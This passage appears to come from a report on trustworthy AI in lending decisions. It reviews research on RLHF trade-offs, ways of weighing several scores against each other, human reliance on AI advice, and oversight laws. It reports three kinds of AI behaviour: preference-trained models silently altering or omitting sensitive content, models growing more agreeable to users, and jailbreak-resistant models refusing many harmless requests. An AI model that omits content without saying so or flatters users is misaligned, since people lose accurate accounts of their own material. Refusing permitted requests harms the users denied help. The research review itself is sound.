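3. They adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

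A newer variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), merges the last two steps and learns from the pairs directly.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small language models with both versions of RLHF, using about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested five properties of the models before and after this training.

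| Property | Test | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Say whether an action is wrong (all 983 were) | Share missed fell from 57% to about 39% |
| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% |
| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to 817 trick questions | Accuracy fell by 25% |
| Privacy | Keep information that the user had asked it to protect | Leaks rose by 12% |
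| Toxicity | Continue sentences likely to provoke abuse | Hardly any change |

The step in which the models learn to imitate preferred answers caused most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness, while the leaks came mainly from the later steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made the models more likely to agree with users and do as they asked. This fits their own tests, in which the right answer to the ethics questions was always yes and agreeing with a stereotype also meant saying yes. A model that had learned to say yes more often would look both more ethical and more prejudiced, even if its grasp of ethics had not changed.

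The largest of these models had about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and today's leading models get far more varied training. The percentages are therefore of historical interest, but the underlying problem remains. People who compare two answers choose the one they like, and nobody in this dataset was asked to judge privacy.

In 2026, Deniz and colleagues reported a newer form of the conflict. Across the 121 language models they tested, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to answer fewer harmless requests (a moderate correlation of −0.39). Claude 3.5 had the best score for safe answers, 99.3, but refused about one harmless request in three. Still, GPT-5 scored 90.2 for resisting jailbreaks and 87.9 for answering harmless requests, so a model can do fairly well at both. Privacy was almost unrelated to most other properties, so these results give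 developers no reason to expect safety training to improve or weaken it.

Deniz and colleagues also found a conflict that depends on the training method. One small model's score for handling deliberately misleading wording fell from 56.9 to 2.6 when developers trained it to imitate the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. A different training method did much less harm to the same model's score and improved another model's.

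The other result concerns faithfulness, or sticking to the material a user supplies. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on preferences change unsafe or sensitive content without telling the user. The effect was stronger in larger models and grew during the later stages of training, most of all during DPO, which also made it harder to notice. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem.

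This could matter to the nurse, who might explain in her application that she missed two payments while escaping a violent partner. If the bank's agent summarises her letter for an officer and leaves out the violence without saying so, the summary is more polite but no longer gives the reason for the missed payments. The officer can't allow for something she doesn't know is missing. Flagging the omission wouldn't make the agent any less safe, so it seems developers could at least make this conflict visible.

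### Turning several scores into one verdict

Conflicts between properties are easy to find. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) covers five properties (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the honest statement of uncertainty) and gives a published example of each one harming each of the others. Cresswell looked for harm and left out cases where one property helps another, so the survey shows that any two of these properties can conflict, but not how often they do or how large the conflicts are. The possibility of conflict is a good reason to retest every property after changing one.

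A bank that can't achieve all the properties together needs an aggregation rule, which turns several scores into one verdict. Suppose the bank is choosing between two systems with these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Accuracy | Security | Fairness | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.4 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

System A ranks higher by mean score, and system B ranks higher by lowest score. Both were measured correctly, so the choice between them depends on which rule is used.

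**Weighted sum.** The bank multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If fairness has the weight *w* and the other two properties share the rest equally, A scores 0.9 − 0.5*w* and B scores 0.7 for any *w*. The bank should choose A if *w* is below 0.4 and B if it is above. With equal weights, *w* is 0.33 and A leads, but a fairly small disagreement about the weight of fairness could reverse the result. A weighted sum makes explicit how much of one property the bank would trade for another, but it also lets excellent security make up for any amount of unfairness.

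**Minimum thresholds.** The bank sets a floor for each property and rejects any system that falls below one. A floor of 0.3 rules out neither system, 0.5 rules out A, and 0.8 rules out both. This method suits legal duties, which a bank must meet however accurate its system is. But a floor gives the vendor no reason to exceed it, and a floor of 0.5 rejects a score of 0.49 and accepts 0.51 even when the test isn't precise enough to distinguish them.

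Under **strict priority**, the bank ranks the properties and considers a lower-ranked one only to break a tie. It chooses A if it ranks accuracy first and B if it ranks fairness first. The rule is simple to state and hard to manipulate, but a bank that ranked accuracy first and followed the rule literally would choose a system with no security over a secure one that was 0.001 less accurate.

In a Pareto comparison, one system beats another only if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. By this test, neither A nor B beats the other. A third system that scored 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 would lose to both, and the bank could drop it without deciding which property matters most. The test ranks fewer pairs of systems as the number of properties grows. If scores were random and unrelated, one of two systems would beat the other on all of three properties 25% of the time, but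 on all of nine only 0.4% of the time.

Real scores show the same disagreement between rules. GPT-5 has the highest mean across the nine headings that Deniz and colleagues used, but its lowest score is 68.8. Of the twenty models with the highest means, fifth-placed Gemma4-26B-A4B has the best lowest score, at 70.1. Comparing lowest scores assumes that 70 for privacy is as good as 70 for avoiding false statements, although the scores come from unrelated tests. Making one test harder would lower every model's score on it and could change which property is a model's weakest.

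NIST says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This makes better sense as a warning that a high average can hide a weak property than as a rule that the lowest score decides. Such a rule would make it pointless to improve anything except the weakest property, and NIST can't mean that, since it also holds that some properties matter more than others in a given setting. NIST admits that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its size but not how to resolve it. That depends on the values at stake, and NIST asks only that organisations resolve it transparently and be able to justify their choice.

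A bank would probably do best to combine rules. It could set minimum standards where the law or basic decency requires them, drop any system that another beats on every property, and use weights only to choose among the rest. Because the remaining systems would all be tolerable, a small error in the weights would do less damage.

### Who sets the weights

Whoever chooses the weights after seeing the scores can often choose the winner. The vendor of system A would argue for a fairness weight of 0.3 and the vendor of system B for 0.5, and both figures sound reasonable. The simplest protection is to fix the weights before anyone runs the tests.

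Deniz and colleagues tested how much the weights matter in practice by writing six sets for different users, such as a hospital or a company that wants help with programming. Among the fifteen best models, switching from one set to another reversed 27% of the pairwise rankings on average, and GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places. When they tried 10,000 random sets of weights, the broad division into stronger and weaker models was fairly stable, but the order within each tier was not. A buyer can therefore use such a ranking to draw up a shortlist without settling the weights first. However, the six sets were the researchers' own guesses about what hospitals and programmers need.

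Cresswell advises organisations, before they build anything, to rank the properties with the developers, the users and the people the model will be used to judge. The team then returns to that ranking when properties conflict. The advice is sensible, but Cresswell did not test whether such a group can agree, or whether the team would keep to the ranking the first time that doing so was expensive.

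Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested a procedure for a related problem in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide which organisation receives each food donation. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as poverty and distance. The researchers used those choices to build a model of each person's priorities, then used the models to vote on every new donation. The participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers reported that both the process and the resulting distribution of food became fairer.

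A lender could copy much of this approach. It could show panel members pairs of lending policies, with the wrongful refusals and losses each would cause, and work out the weights from their choices instead of asking them for a number between 0 and 1. But the food study was small, and its participants broadly wanted the same thing. Loan applicants and shareholders often want different things, and someone would still have to decide how many votes each group gets.

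## Do people judge well when to rely on AI?

A bank will probably keep an officer involved in decisions about applicants, however it weighs fairness against accuracy. People who want to reserve decisions for humans insist on it, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that somebody can overrule a high-risk system, and even a bank that delegates most cases passes the doubtful ones to its staff. These arrangements only work if the officer can tell when the model is wrong. Researchers have tested that ability in hundreds of experiments, and the results are mostly discouraging, but they depend a good deal on how the work is arranged.

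### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well the two did it together. To compare tasks as different as reading scans and spotting fake reviews, the paper uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

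People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

| Results included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All 370 | −0.23 |
| Tasks of choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
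| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The pattern in the last two rows appears in two tasks from one of the experiments, in which the AI was 73% accurate on both. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

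Simple arithmetic also works against the human partner. Suppose the bank's model is right in a share *a* of cases. When it is right, the officer's final decision is right in a share *r* of them, and when it is wrong, the officer rescues a share *c*. Together they are right in

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*c*

of all cases, which is better than the model alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *a*(1 − *r*). An officer who spoils 5% of the model's right answers has to rescue 14% of its wrong ones if the model is 73% accurate. At 90% accuracy she has to rescue 45%, and at 95% she has to rescue 95%. She can go from a help to a hindrance without getting any worse at her job, just because the bank bought a better model.

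Results varied widely around these averages, which cover only the tasks and people that researchers chose to study. In more than 95% of the arrangements studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the averages are weak evidence about other ways of sharing work. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone, but with so few experiments, the difference could be due to chance.

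### Studies of generative AI

Most of those experiments used older prediction models. In October 2026 the same researchers published a new analysis restricted to generative AI, the kind behind chatbots (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the data, and they will keep adding new studies as they appear. The first release has 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

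The pattern hardly changed. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that included the AI alone, they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Pairs that divided the work did better on both comparisons, although this is only a correlation. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors probably remain. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take a long time to publish, so most of the models tested are probably well behind those on sale now.

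In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through difficult written cases. Half used their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports a median score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who could use it. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

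The best recent evidence on the other side comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and that Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% by itself, raised it by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

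Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older experiment in which people saw an AI's advice but couldn't reply to it. People who saw the advice did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. A conversation may help because people can ask the model to show its steps and notice mistakes. Some people were consistently better at this than others, and they were not always the ones who did best alone. Their messages tended to show a good sense of what information the model had and lacked.

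This is encouraging for an officer who can question an agent about its credit report, and less so for one who sees only "12%". But both models are old and made many mistakes that a human partner could correct, whereas a model that answered 98% of the questions correctly would leave very few.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and check other information less carefully. It produces two kinds of mistake. A loan officer might approve a loan to a man who has just lost his job because the model gives him a 3% chance of default, or overlook a forged payslip because the model didn't flag it.

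Sánchez describes an experiment on the first kind by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence. Twelve of the other forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, which shows that expertise is only partial protection. The size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary clinics, because the AI was fictitious, it erred far more often than real products do, and no patient's treatment was at stake.

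To study the second kind of mistake, another group tested ten British screening readers on cancers that an AI had failed to mark. The median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer.

Better AI can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI examined résumés less carefully, and made worse choices, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Overreliance may not be entirely specific to AI, however. In another study, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

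### Rejecting right advice

People also abandon useful systems after seeing them fail. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People may take one visible mistake as proof that a machine doesn't work, even though they expect other people to make mistakes.

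*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) describes a participant judging book reviews who stopped taking an AI's advice after it gave two wrong answers. The AI was right 84% of the time, so the participant should have expected about eight wrong answers over the 50 reviews. Another participant, who was judging beer reviews, accepted every recommendation after making several mistakes of their own. Both reacted to a few cases, when they needed to know which kinds of review the AI was good at.

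Aversion to AI can fade outside the laboratory. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

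The rejection rate may have fallen because the radiologists had learned what the software was good at or because they had stopped checking, and it isn't possible to tell which from the rate alone. Radiologists and the software also disagreed when a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the software had not found. In 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days of such a diagnosis, both the radiologist and the software found no clot. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots.

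### Explanations that persuade

Designers often hope that explanations will solve both problems, because a person who can see the AI's reasons should notice when they are bad. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers, so each had room to correct the other. Some workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that had most influenced the answer.

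On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Workers who saw the AI's answers and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw explanations of its answers reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations led people to agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped when the AI was wrong, and people could easily spot most of its mistakes.

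Bansal and colleagues also looked back at earlier studies that had seemed to show the value of explanations. In one of them, people predicting loan defaults did much better with the model's help than without it, but still worse than the model alone. The help closed 68% of the gap between unaided people and the model.

The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 one linked them to larger gains over people working alone. They may both be right. If an AI is usually correct, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them spot its mistakes. The bank should therefore test explanations on cases the model got wrong, to see whether they help people spot the mistakes or just make them more likely to agree.

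### Making people think first

Pilots and surgeons use checklists and pauses to interrupt quick judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested similar interruptions, called cognitive forcing functions, on 199 online participants. For each picture of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures.

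In the ordinary version, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. The researchers compared this with three other versions. In one, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answers. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

| Share who picked out the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
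|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Pictures that the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing functions cut overreliance, measured as the share of wrong suggestions that people followed, from 64% to 48%. They did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and the averages imply that people did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67%, down from 72%). Even with a forcing function, people did much worse where the AI was wrong than people who never saw its advice.

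Participants also found these versions more complex, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, notes that the most effective interruptions are often the most frustrating. A bank could require officers to write down their own estimate before seeing the model's. It would have to pay for the extra time and check that busy officers didn't just enter any number to reach the next screen. The requirement is worthwhile where following wrong advice does far more harm than accepting right advice slightly less often.

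Training is an obvious alternative, but it has been tested little. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the errors' effect.

Officers also need to keep the skill that makes them worth consulting. Four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

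### Radiologists who misweigh advice

Medicine has the most careful studies of professionals using AI. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. They judged each estimate against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

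The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. The AI's advice made them more accurate when it was confident that a disease was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident, usually rightly, that the patient was healthy. Giving radiologists the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had something to contribute.

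Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two mistakes. In a simplified form of their model, a person who starts with some odds and then sees the AI's estimate ends up with

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence).

Someone who weighs the evidence correctly has *b* = 1. The radiologists' *b* was below 1, meaning they gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. By itself this would do no harm, because a person who adjusts their judgment too little, but in the right direction, still ends up better informed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same neglect in a separate experiment, and also found signs that people give an AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate.

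The radiologists' second and worse mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. At the bank, suppose 4% of borrowers default, and that a missed payment roughly doubles the odds, to a probability of about 8%. The officer's estimate and the model's are both 8%, based on the same missed payment. The model's figure tells her nothing new, so she should approve the loan, since the cut-off is 10%. If she treats that figure as a second, separate warning, she doubles the odds again, gets 14% and refuses a loan she would have correctly approved without the model. Even if she counts the second warning at only half weight (*b* = 0.5), she gets 10.5% and still refuses.

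Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. This is the deferral rule from the third view, with the added condition that the person decides without AI help. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, argued similarly in a 2025 editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. RSNA (2025), the radiologists' society that published it, quotes him as saying the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

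### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial tested a different arrangement in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening in which AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, according to Lund University, where much of the research took place.

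| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The second and third rows come from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Cancers that appear between screenings matter because they include the ones that screening missed. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial doesn't establish that AI lowered the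 rate. It also didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

### Why the results differ

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists did badly at combining the AI's probability with their own opinion. In MASAI, nobody had to decide how much weight to give the risk score, because a fixed rule used it to determine whether one or two radiologists read the scan. If the score was wrongly low, the scan lost its second reader, but one radiologist still looked at it.

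The rule also directed attention to the scans where it was most useful. In Norwegian records, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening. If about a tenth of all scans get that score, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, which is consistent with the 44% reduction. But the software gave the top score to only 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, so sorting scans by score can't make up for all the cancers the AI misses.

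But sorting can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in MASAI also saw the AI's marks. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, where AI only marked spots on the screen, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez suggests that such advice works because it is easy to check. A doctor can look at the marked spot and see whether anything is there, but checking a written diagnosis means redoing most of it. No trial has tested this idea directly. The chest X-ray study and MASAI also differed in disease, software and standard of comparison, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of sorting versus advice.

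*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a third arrangement, tested in a study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, so wrong advice couldn't influence their readings. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading.

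A bank could copy either arrangement. It could use the model to send clear files to one officer and doubtful ones to two, without showing anyone the score, or it could call for a discussion whenever the model's output conflicted strongly with the officer's decision. Making the model's predictions easy to check would be harder, because an officer can verify a payslip but can't tell from a file whether the applicant will default.

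### Oversight that gives false comfort

Many laws rely on human oversight without specifying how it should be arranged. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement.

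Green argues that all three approaches expect something most people can't do. An agency can get around the first by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion doesn't help much if people overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases. Meaningful involvement usually requires people to understand the algorithm and not rely on it too much, but the experiments suggest that explanations and good intentions don't reliably achieve either.

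His second step is more troubling. If officials believe that a person will catch the mistakes, they will adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected, and the people who built or bought those algorithms can blame that person when something goes wrong. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a program to score reports of child neglect, stated that the program had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own judgement. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing partly because they remained free to disagree with it. Both the county and the court cited human judgement in defence of the tool, and they could have made the same argument for a bad tool.

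Green would put the burden on institutions. An agency that wanted to adopt an algorithm would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

For a time, a technical fault made Allegheny County's program show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could compare the score with case records and details of the phone call. People can therefore catch some errors in real work, at least when they have information that doesn't come from the system.

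Defenders of oversight can also point out that it gives the nurse a hearing and makes someone answerable for the decision, even if the officer catches no errors. But that doesn't justify telling the public that the officer makes a bad model safe, which is the claim Green mainly criticizes. His demand for evidence seems reasonable even if one rejects the rest of his argument. A bank could add files with known errors to its officers' work and count how many they caught. Article 14 doesn't itself set a share of errors that overseers must catch.

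### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps recommend targets. With its help, the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

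Those facts are fairly well established, although other reports give slightly different numbers of children. Responsibility is less settled officially. Several news organisations have cited American officials who confirmed that the United States was involved. *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that President Trump disputed this in July and dismissed evidence of it as "AI", but that internal Pentagon investigations also hold the United States responsible.

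The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the causes are still allegations. Press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic problem was that the military had not updated its record of the site after the site changed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) names only AI in its headline, but the unreleased review it describes reportedly also blamed old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

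Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

If the account of the outdated record is correct, a reviewer who checked the recommended target against that record would have found that the two agreed, and might have felt more confident. That would repeat the radiologists' second mistake of treating two opinions from one source as independent. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check a separate source, such as a recent photograph. The staff in Allegheny County had that kind of separate evidence.

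Operators may also have had little time. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that they have an "exceedingly small" window to review a target. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, since many people work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets weeks earlier.

People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 passengers, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors. He thinks whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

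Amodei may well be right that a human made the final decision at Minab, but that doesn't show whether the human had a real chance of noticing a school. The Pentagon could answer much of that question by publishing how long the reviewers had, which images they saw, how old those images were, and how often reviewers rejected a target the system recommended.
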